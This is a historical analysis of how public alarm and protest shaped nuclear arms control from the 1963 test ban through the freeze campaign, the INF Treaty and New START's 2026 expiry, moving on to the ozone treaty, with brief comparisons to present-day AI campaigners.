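The main dispute was over how many inspection visits the Soviet Union would allow each year. In the early 1960s American officials wanted to visit a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, or about 20 sites a year. The Soviets usually offered three visits, then withdrew that offer in late 1961. By the end of 1962 they were willing to consider two or three again. The Kennedy administration had come down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

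A narrower treaty avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where no inspectors were needed. Higuchi describes how American opponents of arms control had developed underground testing to contain fallout, so that tests could continue despite the protests. This method helped make the treaty possible by providing the basis for a compromise with the protesters.

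SANE wanted a halt to all tests as a first step towards disarmament, but the governments ended most of the fallout while continuing to develop weapons.

### What moved Kennedy and Khrushchev

The United States raised the idea of a limited test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. Any explanation of the treaty therefore has to include why he changed his mind. American mothers worried about fallout in milk could keep their own government interested, but they had little direct influence on him.

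The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a plausible cause of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, frightened the public again and made both leaders keener to reach an agreement. As with other focusing events, its effect on the public is hard to separate from its effect on the leaders. Its influence was also limited, since talks on inspections failed again a few months later.

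Kennedy had strategic reasons for wanting a test ban. He had supported one since 1956 and hoped it would stop other countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 he warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China worried him most, and his officials considered military action against its nuclear programme. Khrushchev feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. His alliance with China was breaking down, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing as the government that refused to cooperate on an emotional subject. That aim depended partly on public alarm, since refusing would not have embarrassed China if people had not cared about fallout.

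Lawrence Wittner's *Looking Back* makes the best case for the movement, through its account of SANE leader Cousins's meetings with Khrushchev. Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and Kennedy asked him to use the visit to say that the United States sincerely wanted a treaty. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours in December 1962. When the inspection talks stalled, Kennedy sent Cousins back. Khrushchev believed the Americans had misled him about the number of inspections they would accept, but at a six-hour meeting in April 1963 he agreed to treat the dispute as "an honest misunderstanding".

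Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a dramatic speech on peace and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June and announced a halt to American atmospheric tests and new talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Franklin Roosevelt. Negotiators agreed on a text in late July, and the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August 1963.

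Much of what we know about those meetings comes from Cousins's own memoir, but others also thought he was important. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the April meeting helped make history, and Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger doubted that the State Department would ever have proposed such a speech. Wittner shows that a well-connected private citizen mattered. Cousins edited a national magazine and had the trust of a pope and a president, so his success is only indirect evidence that public alarm influenced policy. Wittner argues that Cousins had more influence because he led a movement, which is plausible but hard to measure.

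Higuchi, by contrast, argues that alarm changed what leaders considered acceptable. During the moratorium, residents in parts of the United States and Britain tested their own food and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that they lacked the science to back their assurances. Some political leaders and advisers came to see fallout as morally objectionable even while they treated testing as a matter of national security. Kennedy may have been one of them. When an adviser explained that rain brought fallout to earth, Kennedy reportedly looked out of the window and asked, "You mean it's in the rain out there?"

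This conflicts with Knopf's finding that protest had little influence on the terms of an agreement once serious negotiations began. If Higuchi is right, fear of fallout helps to explain why governments chose to ban tests in the air. But they might have chosen the same terms only because those tests were easy to detect. Knopf's finding is best supported on the details of inspection, where the movement had no visible effect.

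### Winning the Senate

The treaty still needed the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed for the hydrogen bomb, campaigned against it, and the Joint Chiefs had doubts. The Acronym Institute describes a White House tape from July 1963 of Kennedy discussing their opposition with the chairman, General Maxwell Taylor. Burr and Montford believe the treaty would have failed if the chiefs had testified against it. The chiefs supported it after Kennedy accepted conditions, including continued nuclear testing and better monitoring.

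To win over the public, Kennedy also set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins largely directed. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped lead the campaign against testing, recalled that parents flooded senators with letters. He thought the parents' knowledge persuaded senators more than their fear did, because they "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain why it was dangerous. But Commoner was defending his own approach to campaigning, and the letters do not show what senators would have done without them.

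On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Knopf identifies ratification as a stage at which activists can help a president who already agrees with them, as they did here, when the White House was organising public pressure for its own policy. The campaign may have protected the treaty from a late revolt, but with that margin and the Joint Chiefs supporting it, the treaty would probably have passed anyway.

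The movement's influence was therefore greatest at the beginning. It made testing politically damaging and kept a ban on the agenda for years, so an agreement was ready when the two leaders wanted one. Protest is much less likely to have decided the timing.

### Less fallout, more tests

The treaty reduced fallout, as parents had wanted. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again, and strontium-90 in milk, which peaked around 1963 and 1964, fell over the rest of the decade. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the air, China until 1980. According to Higuchi, no country that has declared itself a nuclear power since then has tested in the air. Underground explosions still sometimes leaked radioactive gas and dust across borders, as records published by the National Security Archive (2013) show.

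Estimates of the deaths caused by fallout and the lives saved by the treaty vary enormously. An American government study completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The economist Keith Meyers, whose work Alvarez and Mangano describe, estimated that the Nevada tests alone caused between 395,000 and 695,000 excess deaths, and roughly calculated that the treaty had saved at least 11.7 million American lives. No official estimate comes close to that. The case for premise 3, that the policy reduced the danger, doesn't depend on his figure, because less radioactive material reached people's food after the treaty.

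The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did very little to reduce the danger of nuclear war. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them. About two thirds of all American nuclear tests came after the treaty. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped both countries develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. Most governments did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999.

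Protest faded quickly after 1963. Peace Magazine attributes this partly to exhaustion after a decade of campaigning and partly to the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. Many people also thought the treaty and better relations with Moscow had ended the nuclear crisis. Weapons stockpiles remained, but parents had less fallout in milk to worry about. A government may be able to calm a movement by addressing only the dangers people can see.

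### A treaty without a crowd

Diplomats negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most important nuclear treaty of the decade, when the campaign against testing had largely dissolved. They settled its substance between August 1966 and January 1968, according to the National Security Archive (2019), and it opened for signature in July 1968. The treaty allowed five countries to have nuclear weapons, and the other signatories promised never to acquire them. In return, the five agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament.

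No mass movement comparable to the one over fallout demanded the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, especially after China tested one in 1964, and most of the treaty's obligations fell on those other countries. Earlier protest may have helped indirectly, because in 1961, when testing was a major public issue, Kennedy had created the agency that later handled much of the American negotiating. Still, the superpowers signed a major arms control treaty without mass protest, so it is risky to assume that the 1963 treaty could not have happened without it.

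### Missiles in the suburbs

The next large protest was local. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced Sentinel, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system with nuclear-armed interceptors meant to shoot down the missiles in a small Chinese attack. The army planned to put the interceptors near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities, and Congress approved the money in 1968.

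Residents learned that nuclear warheads would be kept near their homes. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, warned that one could explode by accident. In January 1969 a large and hostile crowd confronted army officers at a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, near the proposed Boston site. Some people feared that a base would make their town a target, and others worried about the value of their houses. Scientists who opposed the system altogether worked alongside people who wanted it built somewhere else, much as opponents of data centres do now.

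In February the new Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, suspended work on Sentinel. In March President Richard Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would use much of the same equipment but would first protect missile silos in Montana and North Dakota, far from the suburbs where residents had objected. A new president might have reviewed the programme in any case, and there were strategic arguments for guarding the silos. But the army had already chosen its sites and had funds to build, and the government stopped work soon after the residents protested. That is fairly strong evidence that the objections helped to move the missiles, though they did not end the programme.

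They did make it a national controversy. In August 1969 an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50-50 tie, with Vice President Spiro Agnew also voting against it. The close vote suggested that Congress might not pay for a much larger system, so the United States had less to lose by giving one up in negotiations. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two sites. They reduced the limit to one in 1974.

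It is less clear how much credit the protesters deserve for the treaty. The American government had urged the Soviets to limit missile defences in June 1967, three months before it announced Sentinel. Experts had been arguing for some time that such defences would encourage both sides to build more offensive missiles. *The emergence of cooperation*, an academic article on the origins of arms control, credits a community of American specialists with a key role in creating the shared ideas behind it. Nixon's supporters said instead that the Soviets negotiated seriously because Safeguard had survived in Congress and the United States had something to trade. If they were right, the protesters helped by coming close to stopping Safeguard, but might have prevented the treaty if they had succeeded.

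In a broader study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) used statistical analysis to separate the effect of protest from other influences on American policy during the Cold War. He found that protest against nuclear weapons contributed significantly to decisions to seek strategic arms control. But his finding concerns the government's willingness to negotiate, which in this case it had shown before people in the suburbs objected.

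The United States finished only one Safeguard base, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew from it to build new missile defences.

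## 1980 to 2026: the nuclear freeze and what lasted

Arms control was in trouble by the end of the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. That December NATO, the Western military alliance, decided to base new American missiles in Europe, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter then asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

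Several large peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, thought this was the wrong demand. At a meeting that December, Forsberg said that if they asked the same of both superpowers, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you," according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

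Forsberg published her proposal, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. She argued that the two arsenals were about equal, so a halt would leave neither side behind and deep cuts could follow. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

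### Why the demand spread

The atomic scientists had frightened Americans in the 1940s, but many Americans responded by wanting more bombs than the enemy had. The sociologist David Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that governments could easily turn back antinuclear movements by replacing the fear of nuclear war with fear of a nuclear-armed opponent. The freeze addressed this problem by limiting American weapons only if the Soviet Union accepted similar limits. Waging Nonviolence points out that the agreement would end if Moscow broke its side.

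Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, also drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then churches, unions and other large organisations, then middle America, and only after that make the freeze an election issue. The campaign attracted little notice until November 1980, when voters in three state senate districts in Massachusetts approved a freeze on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency. Town meetings and city councils elsewhere followed. Catholic bishops, Presbyterians and Baptists supported it.

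On 12 June 1982 a crowd marched through New York to Central Park. Waging Nonviolence puts it at nearly a million, while Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, says hundreds of thousands. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the country's voters. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places.

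Reagan's officials helped the campaign by describing nuclear war as survivable. Thomas Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, recommended ditches covered with doors and soil, and said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it". In one poll from late 1981, three quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years.

Other surveys found much less alarm. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a 1986 review of more than 50 studies by the psychologist Susan Fiske, found that the typical American thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely in the next ten years and seldom worried about one, though people expected to die if it came. A mutual freeze had 77% support, which varied little by sex, age or income, but few people wrote to a politician, gave money or signed anything.

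Support for the freeze was very broad, but the issue was a low priority for most people, so a politician could expect few constituents to base their vote on it. In some polls about eight in ten people backed the idea, but about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep its word, which gave opponents an argument against it.

Meyer doubts that such movements begin with the public. In his account, experts and officials who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public for help. After SALT II failed, several former officials endorsed the freeze, including the diplomats George Kennan and Averell Harriman and the former CIA director William Colby. If he is right, a split among elites partly caused the public's alarm, so it is harder to treat that alarm as the original cause of what followed.

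### What Congress did with it

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution. That August the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 for a rival resolution, backed by the White House, that called for reductions before a freeze. Democrats gained seats in November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

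By then House members had amended the resolution so that a freeze would lapse unless arms cuts followed. Even if the Senate had agreed, the resolution would only have urged the president to negotiate. Three weeks later the House released money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped. Some members voted for both the resolution and the missile money. In October the Senate set the freeze aside by 58 votes to 40, and the United States never adopted one.

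Many strategists thought this was just as well. Krauthammer accused the freeze of "strategic vacuity", meaning that it was empty as a plan for preventing nuclear war, and Rothman now makes the same charge against AI campaigners. Critics pointed out that the Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles, which could reach Western Europe, and that NATO had nothing similar. A freeze would have left the SS-20s in place and cancelled the planned American response. It would also have stopped both countries from replacing vulnerable weapons with ones that were safer from a surprise attack. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the proposal "a false answer" to a real problem.

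Forsberg's supporters replied that the arsenals were equal overall and that each new generation of accurate missiles made a first strike more tempting. They had a good case on the new missiles, but the critics were right that there was a gap in Europe despite the equal totals. Verification was also a problem. The Texas Observer (1982) reported that satellites, radar and seismic sensors could check much of a freeze, but that experts disagreed about whether anyone could monitor warhead production.

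### The European protests and the missiles

NATO decided in December 1979 that it would deploy 572 American missiles in five European countries from 1983, and that the United States would meanwhile offer negotiations that might make the deployment unnecessary. Some of the missiles were Pershing IIs, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes.

Western Europeans had more immediate reasons for alarm than Americans, because a limited nuclear war would have been fought on their territory. Hundreds of thousands demonstrated in Bonn, London, Rome and other cities, and in September 1981 women set up a protest camp outside the Greenham Common air base in England. By one estimate, five million people joined antinuclear demonstrations in the autumn of 1983. Many wanted their own governments to refuse the missiles whatever the Soviet Union did, which went further than Forsberg's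 proposal.

The missiles arrived despite the protests. Margaret Thatcher in Britain and Helmut Kohl in West Germany had both won elections in 1983 while supporting deployment. The West German parliament approved it on 22 November, the first Pershing IIs followed, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The Netherlands was a partial exception. Its government kept postponing the decision, agreed to take cruise missiles only in November 1985, and had none in place when the superpowers banned them two years later. Protest could delay deployment where a coalition government was divided, but not where leaders had just won an election and saw deployment as a test of loyalty to the alliance.

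The demonstrators had more effect on diplomacy. In early 1981 the new Reagan administration was in no hurry to negotiate. Wittner writes in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that West European leaders, who faced protests at home, pressed the administration to resume talks on these missiles, and that it was sharply divided over whether to do so. In November Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, a proposal that became known as the "zero option". Some American officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse, which it did.

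### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983, two days before the West German vote, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about what nuclear war would do to people around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, while other estimates are as low as 80 million. The film was probably the largest fear appeal of the Cold War, although ABC called it apolitical.

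Freeze groups obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties, vigils and speakers. Conservatives expected the film to produce hysteria "at a time when calm resolution to preserve a credible deterrent is called for", as William Rusher, the publisher of National Review, put it. Both sides assumed that a frightening enough film would make people support the freeze. Because the broadcast date was known in advance, researchers could test this assumption by questioning people beforehand as well as afterwards.

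For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans nationwide on the evening ABC broadcast *The Day After*, some before the film and some after. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views on armaments or nuclear war, and it produced no new wave of activism. The one surprising change was a rally effect that helped Reagan. This may have been partly because George Shultz, the Secretary of State, appeared on ABC right after the film to say that preventing such a war was already American policy.

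Surveys taken on the same evening can only measure a first reaction. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed a household sample two weeks before the film and again after the broadcast. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and were less inclined to want to survive. They were also less confident that their political actions could help prevent one, yet more likely to say they intended to act, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the effects appeared among people who had not seen it, so the weeks of publicity probably mattered as much as the broadcast.

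Fiske's review covered dozens of studies of the film, which used national, local and student samples at intervals from minutes to months. Study after study found no effect on what people wanted the government to do. Nuclear war became more salient to viewers, but this faded after several weeks. Some viewers contacted antinuclear groups, mostly for information. Fiske reports no change in people's sense of their own political influence, while Schofield and Pavelchak found a decline. Neither result supports the theory that fear makes people feel powerful.

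Opinions didn't move partly because most Americans already wanted a freeze. The campaign lacked people who would act on that view. Fiske found that activists differed from everyone else mainly in thinking about nuclear war a great deal and believing they could do something about it. A film can get people thinking about nuclear war for a few weeks, but this one didn't address whether they could do anything about it.

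President Reagan saw the film before it aired. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, wrote on 10 October that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He added that his reaction was "one of our having to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that nuclear war never happened. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's words and policy. Reagan gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. But he had also learned of a NATO exercise in November that alarmed Soviet commanders, and he was about to run for re-election, so the film was at most one influence among several.

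Overpeck finds no immediate effect on policy. Reagan still insisted on putting the missiles in Europe, and he wanted faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles that opponents called "Star Wars". The diary shows that the film frightened him as its makers intended, but that he concluded he needed the weapons he already had.

### Words, talks and weapons

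The freeze campaign had its clearest effect on what officials said. Early in Reagan's presidency, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress that American forces should be able to "prevail" in a nuclear conflict. In April 1982, about a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He told those protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, recalled that the White House took the movement seriously as a threat to its support in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election.

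Meyer calls this a small but significant influence. This report doesn't count speeches as policy, and by that autumn Reagan was also claiming that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign. But leaders kept using the sentence after the campaign faded. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev put it in a joint statement in 1985, and the five original nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

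Protest also helped bring the administration back to negotiations. NATO had already promised talks on the European missiles, so some were likely anyway, but pressure from allied governments affected when they began. The evidence that protest mattered is stronger for the talks on long-range weapons. Reagan, who had opposed SALT II, did not propose new negotiations until May 1982, when the freeze campaign was close to its peak. They opened in June. This episode fits well with Knopf's broader finding that protest made American governments more willing to negotiate but had little influence on the terms. By the end of 1983, though, the Soviets had left both sets of talks, and negotiations did not restart until 1985.

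There is much less evidence that the freeze campaign reduced weapons budgets, and military spending rose steeply. Meyer argues that the government built fewer MX missiles and B-1 bombers than its planners had proposed, and built them more slowly, partly because of campaigns against them. The MX figures partly support him. Carter had planned 200 missiles, Reagan asked for 100, and in 1985 Congress limited deployment to 50. But ranchers and the Mormon church had opposed the original plan to base the missiles in Utah and Nevada, and Congress never liked any of the proposals for protecting them from attack. The B-1 is a weaker example. Reagan asked for 100 bombers and got them, so Meyer's reduction must be measured from a larger plan that Carter had cancelled in 1977.

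Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, while the House was preparing to debate the freeze. He seems to have believed in SDI, which offered frightened voters a different way to escape nuclear war, through a new weapons programme. It also drew attention away from the freeze campaign.

In November 1984 Reagan won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Most voters also supported it but chose Reagan for other reasons, as one would expect of a popular policy that few people vote on. Reagan's softer language may also have reassured people. Meyer argues that movements fade when governments appear to be managing a problem, even if they have not solved it.

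*Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, by NuclearBan.US, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, gives a harsher assessment. It says that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, which is nearly true of weapons but overlooks the return to talks. It also says that the peace movement almost disappeared after the 1984 election. That is about right, since the freeze campaign lost most of its activists and merged with SANE in 1987. The paper instead attributes the treaty that followed to boycotts of companies in the nuclear business and divestment from them.

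### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, including the SS-20s and the Pershing IIs. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, quote Reagan's boast that earlier treaties had merely written down the status quo. The Soviet Union also let American inspectors into its missile sites, after refusing for a generation to agree on inspections for a full test ban.

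The American offer had changed little since the zero option of 1981, which the treaty closely resembled. One speaker on a panel at Brookings (2012), a Washington think tank, admitted that he had been very sceptical at the time that Moscow would ever accept the zero option. Any explanation of the treaty must therefore account for why the Soviet leadership changed its mind, as with Khrushchev in 1963.

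Supporters of Reagan's build-up say that it left Moscow no choice. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," President George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992, in a passage Wittner quotes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has taken a similar view. The best evidence for the strategic case against the freeze is that the United States had missiles in Europe to trade away only because it had ignored the protesters. If the freeze had taken effect in 1982, the Soviets would have kept their SS-20s, and it is hard to see what they would have gained by giving them up.

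The build-up explains the timing less well. The Soviets walked out of arms talks when the American missiles arrived, and they made their large concessions only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Gorbachev and two senior colleagues, Anatoly Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, denied that American military strength had intimidated them. They would have been reluctant to admit it, but the dates support their account.

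A second explanation is that Reagan wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. The historian Stephan Kieninger writes that Reagan considered them a greater enemy than Soviet communism, and credits Shultz with patiently building trust between Reagan and Gorbachev. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders discussed abolishing nuclear weapons before the talks broke down over SDI. A president who cared only about military advantage would not have discussed this. If Reagan's conviction was genuine, he needed less pushing from protesters than they supposed, although that conviction had not produced an agreement in his first four years.

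David Nathan's *Elusive Equality*, a thesis on the treaty's history, emphasises new ideas and personal relationships in Gorbachev's decision to stop insisting on nuclear equality and make many concessions. This explanation fits the dates best. The Soviet economy also could not easily support the arms race, and in early 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition of a deal on the European missiles.

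Defenders of the peace movement answer that some of Gorbachev's ideas came from them. Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes how scientists and doctors from both sides of the Cold War met and passed arguments to Soviet officials. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and the next year he let American scientists install seismic instruments near the main test site, which his predecessors would have treated as spying. He later said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of scientists and antiwar organisations. He had diplomatic reasons to flatter them, but the seismic stations are evidence that the scientists had access and that he acted on their proposals.

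But their influence was distinct from that of public alarm. An American physicist could talk to Gorbachev's advisers without a million people rallying in Central Park. The crowds may have helped indirectly by showing Soviet leaders that Western voters would not support an attack on the Soviet Union and would welcome a deal, but nobody has found a document showing that this was decisive.

Meyer argues that such evidence will always be scarce because governments prefer not to credit protesters. He therefore looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without a movement. He counts Reagan's return to arms control as one, and thinks it later gave Gorbachev room for the reforms that ended the Cold War. *Freeze!* (2021), Henry Maar's history of the campaign, also says the campaign helped create the conditions for the end of the Cold War. Meyer's claim about Reagan is convincing, but his claim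 about Gorbachev depends on a long chain of events in which almost everything else in Soviet politics also played a part.

Protest probably made it more likely that the United States would make an offer, and that a conservative president would want to be seen making it. The offer may even have bound the government more than officials intended, because it is difficult to reject your own proposal once the other side has accepted it. But without a Soviet leader like Gorbachev, the zero option would probably have remained clever public relations.

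Some antinuclear activists consider the result a defeat. One, replying to Waging Nonviolence's article on the campaign, complained that the freeze had led Americans to accept arms control instead of disarmament. He said both sides made a show of retiring obsolete weapons while more accurate ones let them hit the same targets with fewer warheads.

### Deep cuts without a crowd

Arms reductions sped up after the freeze campaign faded, which suggests that public alarm was not necessary for them. In July 1991 Bush and Gorbachev signed START I, which capped each country at 6,000 long-range warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Brookings (2016) notes that it was the first agreement to reduce the superpowers' strategic weapons instead of only limiting them. Talks on the treaty had opened in 1982 under pressure from the freeze campaign, but few Americans were demonstrating when it was finished.

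In September 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that he would withdraw most of the smaller American nuclear weapons deployed abroad and at sea. Gorbachev replied within days with similar measures, although no treaty required either of them to act.

As the Soviet Union broke up, American experts feared that nobody would be in control of its weapons, or that someone would steal them. In late 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million helping the Soviets secure and dismantle their arsenal. A similar idea had failed only weeks earlier because members did not want to send money to Moscow, but briefings from a small group of specialists seem to have changed their minds. The programme later paid to scrap thousands of warheads and missiles, and helped Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan give up the weapons they had inherited.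 The alarm behind it was largely confined to people who already had access to Congress.

These measures make it very hard to argue that reducing nuclear danger requires mass alarm, but they don't show that alarm is useless. Wittner claims that the freeze campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, and the United States and the Soviet Union had indeed stopped much of what Forsberg wanted them to stop. But the Soviet Union had also collapsed by then, which is a major alternative explanation for the change.

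### How the testing stopped

The case that the movement changed policy is stronger on testing, and strongest in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons near Semipalatinsk for forty years. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from underground tests. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet parliament, dropped his prepared speech during a television appearance and called a public meeting. Thousands came. They named their movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet test sites, and collected more than a million signatures.

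It is unusually clear in this case who was afraid and of what. Families near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site in Kazakhstan blamed the tests for cancers and birth defects, and they demanded that the site be closed. The Soviet authorities cancelled most of the tests planned for the rest of 1989 and carried out the last one there in October. Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's leader, closed the site in August 1991, and it has stayed closed.

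Gorbachev already favoured a test ban, and Nazarbayev gained authority by standing up to Moscow. Political reform was also essential, because a few years earlier the police would have broken up the movement. Still, officials changed a testing schedule after people protested against it, which is better evidence that public alarm changes policy than the American freeze campaign produced. Like the campaigns over fallout and missile bases in the 1950s and 1960s, the movement was about a danger to people's own families that a single government could remove.

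The Soviet Union announced a wider halt to its tests in October 1991, which helped members of Congress who wanted an American halt. In 1992 Hatfield, who had sponsored the freeze ten years earlier, joined Senators James Exon and George Mitchell in proposing a nine-month moratorium followed by strict limits on testing. Congress attached the proposal to a spending bill that included money for a particle accelerator in Texas, Bush's home state. Bush disliked the restriction but signed the bill that October, a month before the presidential election. The United States had carried out its last test in September, and later presidents continued the moratorium.

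This law enacted one of Forsberg's three demands, and it had a sponsor who had worked with her campaign. Peace groups that had survived the 1980s lobbied for it. But nuclear war was a minor issue in 1992, when voters cared mostly about the economy, and the Soviet threat that had justified testing was gone. The freeze's most lasting contribution may have been a few committed legislators and organisations that were still active when an opportunity came, long after most people had stopped being afraid.

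### The ban treaty and the position in 2026

In July 2017, 122 governments voted at the UN for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of groups, had promoted it with sympathetic governments and the Red Cross. They emphasised what the weapons do to human bodies and how little any hospital could do to help. ICAN won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty came into force in January 2021.

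No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. Neither has any NATO member, as Reed (2024) acknowledges in *Seismic Impact*, an otherwise optimistic account of what such campaigns achieve. Reed sees the treaty as a way to make nuclear weapons less legitimate over time. It may do that, but so far it binds only governments that had no such weapons. ICAN was able to get the treaty adopted without frightened crowds in the nuclear-armed countries, but it could not get those countries to sign.

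The older agreements have meanwhile collapsed. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. Gassert and colleagues describe the state of disarmament thirty years after the signing as dismal. Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban in November 2023. New START, the 2010 successor to START I, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, so no treaty now limits the world's two largest arsenals.

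The halt to testing has also come under pressure. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

The reductions in warheads have lasted better than the treaties. Reed gives a peak of about 63,000 warheads in 1985, and other counts put it closer to 70,000. Nine countries now have roughly 12,000, including several thousand retired warheads that the United States and Russia have yet to dismantle. The total has kept falling only because those two countries are dismantling old warheads faster than others are adding new ones. China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2019.

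## 1987 to 2010: the ozone treaty and the first climate laws

On 16 September 1987, three months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Delegates from more than sixty countries had met in Montreal to negotiate it. The protocol has outlasted most of the nuclear treaties. Every country has ratified it, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*. Campaigners who wanted a similar agreement on climate change soon learned how unusual the protocol was.

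The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers liked because they were neither flammable nor toxic. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules because the reaction leaves it intact, as the encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* explains. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it causes more skin cancer. Researchers had estimated in 1971 that a 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

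### From spray cans to a treaty

American shoppers reacted before their government did. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports that they soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, although an executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told senators that the theory of ozone depletion was "purely speculative". In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, and production of CFC sprays fell by nearly 95%. Sunstein points out that skin cancer is easy to picture and that people could give up spray cans without real hardship.

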